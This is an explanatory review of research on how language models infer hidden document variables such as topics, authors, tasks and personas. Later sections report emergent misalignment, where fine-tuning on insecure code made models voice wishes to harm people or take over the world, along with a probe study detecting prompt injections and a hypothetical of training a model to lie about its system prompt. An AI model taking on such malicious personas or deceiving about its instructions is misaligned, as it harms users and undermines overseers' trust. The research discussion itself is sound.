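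Suppose each topic has ten equally likely words, and 40% of a document's visible words are about music. A hidden word then has a 0.04 probability of being any particular music word. A network that spreads its attention evenly over the visible words can compute this if each visible music word adds 0.1 to the score of every music word and nothing to the scores of other words, since 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Li and colleagues show that the best weights have this block pattern, apart from corrections for the way the training task corrupts words. The pattern can arise in the word embeddings or in the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on from each word. If the researchers freeze one, the other can compensate.

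The key and query matrices, which determine where a network attends, hardly change at first because they start near zero and the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. Meanwhile, the value matrix grows, and once it has its block pattern, words begin to attend more to words of their own topic. The researchers found the same tendency in five BERT-style models pretrained on natural text, using words that LDA assigned clearly to one topic. Attention between different words of the same topic was 1.3 to 2.1 times as strong as between words of different topics, compared with a ratio of 1.00 in an untrained BERT.

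The proof assumes infinitely long documents, in which word frequencies determine the topic proportions exactly. It explains how a network can learn which words belong together, but does not address uncertainty about the topics after only a few words. It also strengthens the case for doubting the GPT-2 result. Trained embeddings group words by topic before the network has read any context, so averaging them might reproduce much of the gap between the trained and untrained GPT-2.

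The word-embedding baseline would test this, but Zhang and colleagues ran both it and their cross-corpus control only on synthetic data. The cross-corpus control tests whether the result depends on the corpus that the network was trained on. If the probe did equally well on a network trained on other topics, its success would come from the identity of the words and the probe's own training. This control can show that the network has learned something about the corpus, but not whether it learned topics as properties of words or infers a topic from the context, because training on the right corpus can lead to both.

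The topic proportions that LDA infers depend only on the word counts, so a network that only recorded those counts in a convenient form could match the proportions perfectly. Averaging the activations also combines evidence from all positions, which the network would otherwise have to do itself. A stricter test would read the topic from the last token alone, where the network needs it to predict what comes next, and compare the result with an average of GPT-2's input embeddings.

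### Rebuilding predictions from topics

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, start from the model's predictions instead of a separately fitted LDA. At each position, their method takes the activations of Llama 3.2 1B at the last token and proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the activations into a probability distribution over topic proportions θ.
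2. The method draws a θ from this distribution.
3. A decoder combines the topics' word distributions, weighted by θ, into a prediction for the next word.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the topics to minimize

−E[log p(w | θ)] + λ KL(q(θ | context) ‖ p(θ))

Here w is a word drawn from Llama's own predictions, q is the encoder's distribution and p(θ) is a prior. The first term rewards a close match to Llama, and the second keeps q near the prior. The method covers only the 2,000 most frequent words of a corpus to keep training stable.

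GPT-4o rated how well the words in each topic belong together, on a scale from 1 to 3. With 50 topics on a news corpus, the new method averaged 2.74, compared with 2.44 for the best competing topic model and 1.86 for LDA. The paper claims consistent gains over all competitors, though with 100 topics on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, one competitor scored 2.78 and the new method 2.76. The researchers also used the inferred topics to choose examples for prompts and report gains in classification and summarization.

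These scores show that the topics make sense to a reader, but they don't measure how much of Llama's prediction the topics can reproduce. The method assumes that the next word depends on the context only through θ. That is true for documents generated by LDA but not for prose, where the word after "Mount" depends on more than the subject. To fit such predictions, θ would have to change from word to word, so it would no longer be a document variable. The encoder's posterior also belongs to the topic model that the researchers fitted to Llama, and Llama itself may compute its predictions in a completely different way.

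### Context neurons

The language of a text is a simpler candidate for a document variable than its topic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for it with sparse probes, which may use only a few neurons or even one, where a neuron is a single unit in a transformer's feed-forward layer. They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code in the programming language Go, or in US patents.

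Such neurons can help to resolve ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, but one neuron responded to it only in Go code, so the neuron must depend on the context. This answers, for one variable, the objection that a probe detects only the identity of the words.

Gurnee and colleagues then fixed one neuron's activation at zero and measured the loss. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest can spread the same information over many more of them.

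Even an 8% increase in loss is small compared with the effect of removing all information about the language. Suppose a text is equally likely to be in any of ten languages with no words in common. If a predictor had no information about the language before each token, its loss would be higher by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per token. If the normal loss were 4 bits per token, an 8% increase would be 0.32 bits. The smallest model probably represents the language in other ways, or infers it again from nearby words.

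The neurons also respond to more local conditions than a document variable should. The French neuron became active at French names in other languages' texts, and many of the code neurons became inactive inside comments, although neither a name nor a comment changes the language of the document. These neurons may encode the type of text at the current position, which usually stays the same over long stretches of text. If so, they are closer to a slowly changing hidden state than to a fixed θ.

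### Features that stay active across a passage

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. So researchers also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues found features for Arabic script, Hebrew and base64 (a format that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits). Holding one of these features at a high value made their small model produce the corresponding kind of text. Language and format are easy cases, though, because a single token in Arabic script reveals the script.

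Standard sparse autoencoders process each token separately and often find features for small local patterns, such as the end of a sentence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) divides the features into two groups. Training encourages the "high-level" features, 20% of the total, to have similar values at neighboring tokens of the same text and different values in different texts. The other 80% account for what the high-level features leave out. This division resembles the one between topics and grammatical states in the 2005 model by Griffiths and his co-authors.

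The researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, then ran Gemma 2 2B on it. The most active features stayed fairly steady within each text and mostly switched at the boundaries between texts. On multiple-choice exam questions, the high-level features clustered by subject, although nobody had supplied subject labels.

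The features' steadiness is weak evidence on its own, because training rewarded it. The subject clusters are stronger evidence, because they depend on what the model represents. The choice of training pairs affects what the features capture. When the researchers paired each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbor, probe accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for identifying which question a token came from and fell by 10 for identifying parts of speech.

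*Priors in Time* (2025) splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier activations and a novel part. A document variable should appear in the predictable part once the context has revealed it, but so should a word that the grammar requires.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid deciding in advance which features should persist. They first checked standard sparse autoencoders on Pythia and Gemma. After a feature became active, some extra signal along its direction remained in the activations at later tokens. This signal faded more slowly in real documents than in control text made of sentences from different documents. Both kinds of text have normal sentences, so the difference must come from continuity between sentences. Nothing in these autoencoders' training favored persistence, so this is good evidence that ordinary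 activations carry document-level information.

Their own autoencoder then gives each feature a state h, updated at every token by

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

where a_t is the feature's activation at the current token and λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. At λ = 0.99, the state takes 69 tokens to fall by half if the feature stops firing. Most features learned a small λ, and a minority learned a large one. The fast features fired relatively often at nouns, while the slow ones favored punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may collect information about the preceding text.

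The researchers also joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Choosing the slowest features first worked almost as well as choosing features using subject labels. In plots, the slow features separated subjects more clearly than the model's raw activations did. But h averages over many tokens, as the probe in *Deep de Finetti* did, so the autoencoder combines some of the information across tokens itself. A subject that can be read from h may therefore not be readable from the model's activations at that one token.

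Luo and colleagues also retrained the temporal autoencoder for comparison. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they found that the high-level features were smoother than the low-level ones in Gemma, but the two groups' results for Pythia conflict. On a measure where lower values mean smoother features, Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for Pythia's high-level features and 0.17 for its low-level ones, while Luo and colleagues obtained 0.18 and 0.11. The division into document-level and local features may therefore depend on details of training.

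### Uncertainty, blends and memory

If a probe outputs "half sports, half finance", the document may be an even blend of both topics, or it may have a single topic that the network can't yet identify. In the second case, but not the first, the output should move towards one topic as the network reads more. The *Deep de Finetti* probe learned to output LDA's topic proportions, so its output measures the blend, not how sure the network is about it.

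To test whether a network tracks the posterior, researchers need to follow the probe's output from token to token. In the example, each "goal" should multiply the decoded odds of sports by four, and an ordinary word should leave them unchanged. Researchers also need to train the probe on short contexts, where even the ideal predictor is often uncertain. Otherwise the probe can learn to produce confident outputs that the network's own predictions do not support. The rectangle experiment by Zhang, Li and Griffiths came closer to such a test, and researchers could extend it by comparing a small model's features with the exact posterior after every token.

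The joined texts offer a rougher check. Suppose an ideal predictor expects a new document at one token in a hundred and is as sure as it can be that the current source is sports. If each token of the next text adds half a nat of evidence for finance over sports, the predictor's probability for finance passes one half at the ninth token. A feature for the current topic should switch on about the same timescale. Bhalla and colleagues saw most features switch near the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts.

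They suggest that the model retains past context. This would not necessarily be an error, since remembering an earlier topic may help the model if that topic returns, as with the two alternating narrators. But such a feature encodes the text's earlier topic rather than a belief about its current one. A probe trained on whole documents cannot distinguish the two, because they always agree in its training data.

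The persistent state h is also a poor match for a posterior over a fixed θ. If a feature fires with strength 1 at every twentieth token, h settles around 0.05 however long the document is, whereas a Bayesian would become almost certain of the topic as evidence accumulated. Like an exponentially decaying cache, h measures how common the feature has been recently.

### Changing the features

If a feature encodes the topic, increasing it should change the subject of the text and leave the grammar intact. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with 30 features and had another language model grade the results. Their high-level features combined the desired content with coherent text better than standard features did. Strong changes to standard features often made the model repeat the same words, which suggests that those features encoded something closer to particular tokens than to a topic.

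Luo and colleagues tested a different persistent fact, whether a transcript contains a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads). Gemma 2 2B read transcripts of another model's work but took no actions itself. A probe trained at the end of the suspicious passage still found a signal in the slow features up to 350 tokens later, while its accuracy on the fast features fell towards chance.

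They then asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and changed its activations along directions taken from the autoencoders. The slow-feature directions had the largest and most consistent effect on the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". The model's answer is therefore sensitive to these directions, but this doesn't show that the model uses them to predict the rest of a transcript, which is what the theory of document variables is about.

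Neither experiment compared the size of the effect with a Bayesian prediction. If an intervention multiplies the odds of sports by four, its effect should depend on how certain the model already is. At even odds, it lowers the probability of "market" from 0.025 to 0.016. At odds of 256 to 1 in favor of sports, the probability is already about 0.0101 and falls only to 0.0100. If the intervention changed both predictions equally, it would be altering the probabilities of certain words directly, regardless of what the model had inferred. Later evidence should also reverse the change, since a few more occurrences of "market" would lead an ideal predictor to favor finance again.

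### Task vectors and function vectors

The most striking interventions concern the task in a prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson looked for a compact encoding of the task that a model infers from examples. Their method works like this:

1. Give the model a few examples, such as "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", followed by an unrelated country and an arrow.
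2. Record the activation vector at the last arrow in one of the middle layers.
3. Run the model on "Peru →" with no examples, and replace the vector at the arrow with the recorded one.

The model now tends to answer "Lima". Across a range of simple tasks, the transplanted vector preserved most of the accuracy that the examples would have given. When the new prompt contained examples of a different task, the model usually performed the vector's task instead.

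Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), traced the effect to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, then added the averages together to form a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations could make the model perform the task without examples, even in the middle of ordinary sentences. Combining the vectors for some tasks could also make the model perform a composite task.

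Both results fit the theory well. If the examples are nearly independent given the task, the ideal predictor needs only the posterior over tasks from them, and one vector could hold that. The transplant also rules out the model merely copying from the examples when it answers, because the new prompt doesn't contain them. This is stronger evidence than any probe result, though it covers only tasks that a few short examples can specify.

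A vector that specifies the right task may still not encode a posterior over tasks. Todd et al. averaged over many prompts, which removes any uncertainty left by individual prompts, and clear examples leave little uncertainty anyway. Ambiguous examples would be a better test. The single example "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two. If these three tasks are equally likely beforehand, a vector encoding the exact posterior, transplanted to "5 →", would give probabilities of one third each to 10, 25 and 7, whereas a vector encoding only one task would put nearly all the probability on one answer. Adding "3 → 6" to the original prompt leaves only doubling, so the vector recorded after it should move the prediction to 10.

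## The author or speaker as the hidden cause

Task vectors encode the task a prompt specifies, but most text also has an author whose opinions and purposes persist throughout. In a product review, the latent variable θ can be the reviewer's attitude, since a review that opens with a complaint about a broken zip will probably not end by recommending the jacket.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turns this into a general claim. He describes the origin of a text in three steps, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of action:

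1. Draw an agent with beliefs B and desires D from the population of writers.
2. Given B and D, the agent forms an intention I to communicate something.
3. The agent expresses the intention in an utterance U.

The training data contain only U, whose probability is

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) p(I | B, D) p(U | I)

with the sum over all B, D and I. This is the mixture formula with the author's state of mind as the document variable. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also claims that these representations affect the model's predictions in the way that a state of mind affects what a person writes.

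### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

For his demonstration, Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 unsigned encyclopedia articles, each with ten propositions and a single author. There are three equally common types of author. A-type authors write propositions from one set, B-type authors from another, and O-type authors from both, even where the two sets contradict each other.

A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. This is about the best possible accuracy if each token is one proposition and the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap. An O-type author then has a 1 in 16 chance of taking the first five propositions from the same set, in which case even a reader with the exact posterior would get the type wrong. A third of the authors are O-type, so that reader's accuracy is 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or 97.9%.

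The encoding also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started it from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Without this intervention, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. The network's articles contradict one another about its toy world, although most are internally consistent. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have beliefs of its own, only to represent those of the author it is imitating.

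For real text he relies on other people's experiments. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing its value controlled the sentiment of generated reviews. Lin and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither prompt contained facts about the test questions.

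Andreas says such results cover only narrow parts of an author's state of mind. He also shows GPT-3 writing about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, although she always made it for them in childhood. No author with coherent beliefs would write this. He suggests that training without labels may lead a model to the wrong hidden variables, and that a fixed number of layers may be too few to compute how a person would pursue a goal. His examples come from models of 2022 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

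### Guessing who wrote a post

Someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine language models could use such clues in the public comments of 520 Reddit users to guess eight attributes of each user. GPT-4, the best of them, got 85.5% right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

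The researchers labeled the profiles themselves, using the same comments, the names of the forums and, for hard cases, a search engine. They did not know the users' true attributes, so the scores measure agreement with well-informed human readers.

They also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to about 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest. Evidence about an author is thus spread across many words, as expected of a document variable.

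This study explicitly asked models to guess the author's background. It shows that the models contain information about how an author's background affects a text, but not that they use this information when they continue one. One test would be whether the hook-turn sentence raises the probability of "tram" or "Melbourne" later in the same user's posts more than a similar complaint about a roundabout does.

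### A chatbot's estimate of its user

A chatbot writes only one side of a conversation, but it can benefit from inferring who is writing the other, because people answer a child and a professor differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known age group, gender, education or social class, then trained linear probes to predict these attributes from Llama 2's activations.

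One set of probes used the activations after an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", which prompts the model to work out the answer. Their best accuracy on new conversations was 94–98%. Another set used the activations at the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and reached 91–96%, so the estimate is available even when the model isn't prompted for it.

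To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted the activations towards contrasting groups and had GPT-4 judge which of two replies suited which group. GPT-4 was right for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, when the directions came from the unprompted probes, and for 80–93% when they came from the prompted probes. Guessing would give 50%. The unprompted probes therefore controlled the replies better, even though the prompted probes were better at reading the attributes. Some shifts also had unexpected effects. For example, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards lower social class it claimed that there were no direct flights.

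Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a display of its estimates about them. The estimates of age, gender and education improved as the conversation went on, as a posterior should with more evidence, and after six turns they were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. The probes were trained on invented users whose messages were meant to reflect their group, so the probes may have relied on stereotypes that real people do not fit.

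One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had inferred he was a woman. A measure of the model's beliefs should reflect such errors, as the display did here. The researchers did not check whether the displayed confidence matched an exact posterior.

### Truthfulness as a trait of an inferred author

A model trained on both medical advice and conspiracy theories might simply repeat the most common claim on each subject. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that it instead learns that some authors are reliable on many subjects. They add a level to the mixture. A persona λ, such as "truthful", determines which authors are likely, and the author θ determines the text:

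p(text) = Σ_λ p(λ) Σ_θ p(θ | λ) p(text | θ)

Suppose half of all authors are right 90% of the time on every subject and the other half 10% of the time. If an author makes one true statement on each of three subjects, the odds that the author is reliable rise to 729 to 1, and a statement on a fourth subject will be true with probability 0.90. If an author's reliability on one subject were instead unrelated to their reliability on the others, that probability would stay at 0.50.

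The researchers tested this with Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true from its activations on the question alone, but only with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.) They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers and tested it on other questions. As a control, they fine-tuned it on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage of true answers.

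| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the large changes on TruthfulQA suggest that the model learned something general. But Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so learning to contradict the question would help a lot. On the separate set, training on true answers produced a gain of only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. Training on false answers had a clear effect there, so the evidence that untruthfulness generalizes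 is better than the evidence that truthfulness does.

They also trained small transformers on equations from several agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and a token at the start of each equation named the agent. When some agents were truthful about all operators, the networks predicted that a new agent who was truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth. When no agent was truthful about all of them, the networks failed to generalize this way. The result shows that the structure of the data matters, but because the token named the agent, the networks did not have to infer the agent from its writing.

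Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from these networks' activations, whichever kind of agent was speaking. The researchers infer that a network computes both answers and then picks one. However, even the truthful agents used the false meaning up to 20% of the time, so an ideal predictor has to give both answers some probability. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how a network would treat an author who always uses the same meaning.

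### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this idea to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. For a training example with prompt x and reply y, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. As Bayes' rule, with c for the character, this is

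p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) p(y | x, c)

They use the idea to explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Suppose a helpful character would write insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 50, so even if those odds start at one in a million, the malicious character is more likely after four examples.

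The same calculation explains a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, helpful and malicious characters will both provide it, so the reply is no longer evidence of which one wrote it. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code with such requests do not become broadly misaligned.

But an incompetent programmer also writes insecure code. If incompetent and malicious characters write it equally often, the training examples don't change the relative odds of the two, and the theory predicts malice only if malicious characters are common enough to begin with. Without a measured prior over characters, the theory explains the direction of the result but could not have predicted its size.

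Studies of activations support the idea of a character more directly. Wang et al. (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in the misaligned versions. Misaligned behavior increased when they raised the feature's activation and decreased when they lowered it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining. Directions taken from early versions of a model could still steer it after post-training, which suggests that post-training adjusts traits the model already represents.

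The feature might instead encode harmful content in general, with no character behind it, and it would still respond to villains' quotations because villains say harmful things. Alternatively, fine-tuning might only weaken earlier safety training. Inoculation prompting is evidence against the second explanation, since the code is the same with and without the explicit request. But it does not establish the persona account, because a model may learn to write insecure code only when asked, which would leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged.

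A better test uses traits unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A general tendency towards harmful text cannot explain this. Either a 19th-century speaker or a 19th-century document can explain it, so the theory of document variables does not need to assume a person in this case.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different problem. It reports that assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories take on traits from human characters who resemble them, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the assistant. The stories could be evidence about a group that includes the assistant, as in the two-level mixture of personas and authors. A simpler explanation is that the model uses overlapping representations for similar characters, so changing one character's representation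 also changes the other's.

Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, because a second pass over the training data changes a network's weights again, whereas a Bayesian learns nothing from seeing the same example twice.

### One formula for prompts and steering

Instructions, examples and changes to activations (steering) can all shift a model's persona. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior, then test whether the two combine as Bayes' rule requires.

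The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether various statements were something it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. To steer the model, they averaged its activations on each of two contrasting sets of inputs, subtracted one average from the other, and added m times the difference to its activations.

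Let c be the persona and c′ its absence. As in the likelihood-ratio argument of Xie and colleagues, independent and equally informative examples would add to the log odds of c in proportion to their number, N. The models learn more slowly than that, so the researchers use N^(1−α) instead. If the activations encode the log odds along a straight line, steering adds an amount proportional to m, whatever the context. Together, this gives

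log [p(c) / p(c′)] = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where the probabilities are those after steering and N examples, b is the log prior odds, and a, b, γ and α are fitted to the data. The persona becomes the more probable once N exceeds

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2. The table shows the probability of an answer that matches the persona.

| Examples | Steering against it (m = −1) | No steering (m = 0) | Steering towards it (m = 1) |
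|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Steering changes the probability most when the model is uncertain, and it shifts the number of examples needed from 36 to either 16 or 64. The experiments on topic features lacked this kind of quantitative check.

For five personas, the formula's predictions at held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and its predictions of N* had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values. This is good evidence that the two effects add in log odds, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because steering would give the same formula whether it changed the prior or supplied a fixed amount of evidence.

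The exponent also differs from that of exact updating on independent examples, for which α would be 0. In the table's example, the hundredth exchange adds a twentieth as much to the log odds as the first. Bigelow and colleagues fitted average behavior, considered only two alternatives at a time, and found that the formula fails when steering is too strong. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

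If prompts work by shifting a posterior, one could also search for prompts by their effect on it. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) do this in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* for small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, but they have not applied the method to personas.

### Several voices, a liar and a fixed character

When a text has several speakers, a predictor needs a separate belief about each one. If a user claims that the moon landings were faked, the predictor should expect more conspiracy theories from the user, but not necessarily from the assistant. Stories add another level, because the narrator knows things that the characters do not. In one of Andreas's GPT-3 examples, Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox so that Lou will not notice. The story makes sense only if Lou does not know what Syd knows. A systematic test would give the same remark to different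 speakers and check whose later lines change.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding a second voice to ordinary training documents. Guided by a written set of values, a language model writes short first-person reflections on each document, each preceded by a special marker. The documents still have many authors, but the reflections always come from the same persona, so an ideal predictor should expect that persona after the marker, whatever the document's author is like. Post-training then has to attach the assistant to this persona instead of assembling one from a mixture.

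Lying is harder to infer. A seller who advertises a car as accident-free may believe it or may be lying, and the advertisement is the same in both cases. In Andreas's terms, different beliefs and desires can produce the same intention. Reading the advertisement therefore does not change the odds that the seller is lying, and a model that predicts only advertisements has no reason to distinguish the two cases. Training rewards the distinction only in documents that later reveal whether the seller was lying, such as a court record or a novel that reports the seller's thoughts. The experiments by Joshi and colleagues do not test whether models make this distinction, because they classify statements as true or false regardless of what the writer believes.

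A chat model is a hard case for a different reason, which is that its developers want the speaker to be the same in every conversation, ideally leaving nothing to infer. But the persona experiments with Llama show that enough examples can override the usual character, so it acts as a strong prior rather than a constant. Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that emotional conversations can also move a model's activations away from the region typical of the Assistant, changing its behavior. Post-training also often rewards good replies instead of accurate prediction, so the proof that the ideal predictor is Bayesian no longer applies. The Bayesian account of a chat model therefore depends on how much of the structure learned in pretraining survives.

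Chat models also do things that no plausible character would do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model expected the Assistant both to know arithmetic and to answer "No" to questions of this kind. They attribute other odd mistakes to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. These explanations are plausible, but if every strange reply can be explained as a poor portrayal of the Assistant, strange replies can't test the theory. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits account for all of a model's behavior, or whether the network might also have goals that belong to no character.

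Predictions about training are easier to test. Suppose developers want a model not to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). They could train it to reply that it does not know the instructions, or that it cannot share them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie. According to the persona selection model, training on the first reply should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

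## Whether inferring document variables is world modeling

Suppose a language model infers from a few sentences that a post about chest pain comes from a physician. It then has information about a person as well as the text. Some researchers would call this a small world model, while others reserve the term for something more like a map or a simulation. Much of their disagreement is about how to define "world model".

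### Definitions of a world model

Under the least demanding definition, a network has a world model if it encodes the hidden causes of its data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) supposes that hidden variables z produce the data x through a function ψ. A representation has learned the world model if it recovers z up to a simple change, such as reordering the variables or flipping their signs. This assumes that the data determine z exactly. A few sentences are rarely enough to identify their author, so for document variables the closest equivalent to recovering z is an accurate posterior.

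Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a version that experimenters can test. Let φ be a simple function that picks out one aspect of the world, such as a human judge's rating of a reviewer's mood. Let g be a simple function of the network's activations, such as a linear probe. The network contains a model of that aspect if, to a good approximation,

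g(activations) = φ(world)

The network does not have to predict the effects of actions. But this definition alone would admit trivial cases, so they add three conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same answer.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output does.
- It is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

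They expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

Other researchers require the representation to share the structure of what it represents. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real objects and processes, including people with beliefs and desires. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower definition that leaves out causes and change. A network that represents how fruits are arranged on a graph can work out a two-step route that a lookup table of neighboring fruits does not list.

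In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, a world model also has to support intervention. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) first trained a large network to model an environment, then trained a small controller that used this model to choose actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions. The definition contains two separate requirements, since a system could track changes without being able to predict what an untried action would do.

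Counterfactuals are harder still, because they concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Some cognitive scientists use "world model" to mean a probabilistic causal model, which can answer such questions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a very strong meaning of the term and argue that weaker ones are interesting enough to keep.

### The argument in four premises

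The case for treating document-level inference as world modeling runs as follows:

1. Documents have hidden causes, such as their authors and subjects.
2. A predictor can reach low loss only by inferring these causes.
3. What it infers concerns the causes themselves, and not only the statistics of words.
4. What it infers has the structure that a world model needs.

People and events cause texts, but a critic can object that the hidden variables in a mixture need not be those causes, because many choices of θ fit the same texts. Zhang, Chen and Chen cite a theorem that, for continuous variables, one can always construct different hidden variables that have the same distribution and fit the data equally well. A defender can reply that the physician existed before her post, whether or not statistics can identify her. This reply works for causes that we can identify independently of the text,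 but less well for a genre, which may only be a convenient way to group documents.

The second premise is too strong. Zhang, Li and Griffiths showed that the ideal predictor needs only a predictive sufficient statistic. A network could obtain one from many separate rules that don't represent the cause. For a single task, these rules are at most as complex as inferring the cause, by the measure Zhang, Chen and Chen use. But a network with many tasks can compute the hidden variables once and reuse them. Computing ten two-valued variables adds at most 100 units of complexity, so if knowing them makes each task two units simpler, the shared solution is simpler overall once there are more than 50 tasks. Next-token prediction includes a great many tasks, so a bias toward simple solutions favors inferring causes. Low loss therefore makes such inference plausible but does not require it.

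*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) raises a difficulty for the third premise. A model trained only on text gets its evidence about events through reports, and how often people report something does not match how often it happens. Writers mention black sheep, for example, partly because white ones are unremarkable. Wu cites a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, in which the colors that text-only models associated with objects matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched human judgments. A model can thus predict reports well and still be wrong about the world. Wu accepts, however, that reports can contain measurements and experimental results, so learning from reports does not rule out causal knowledge.

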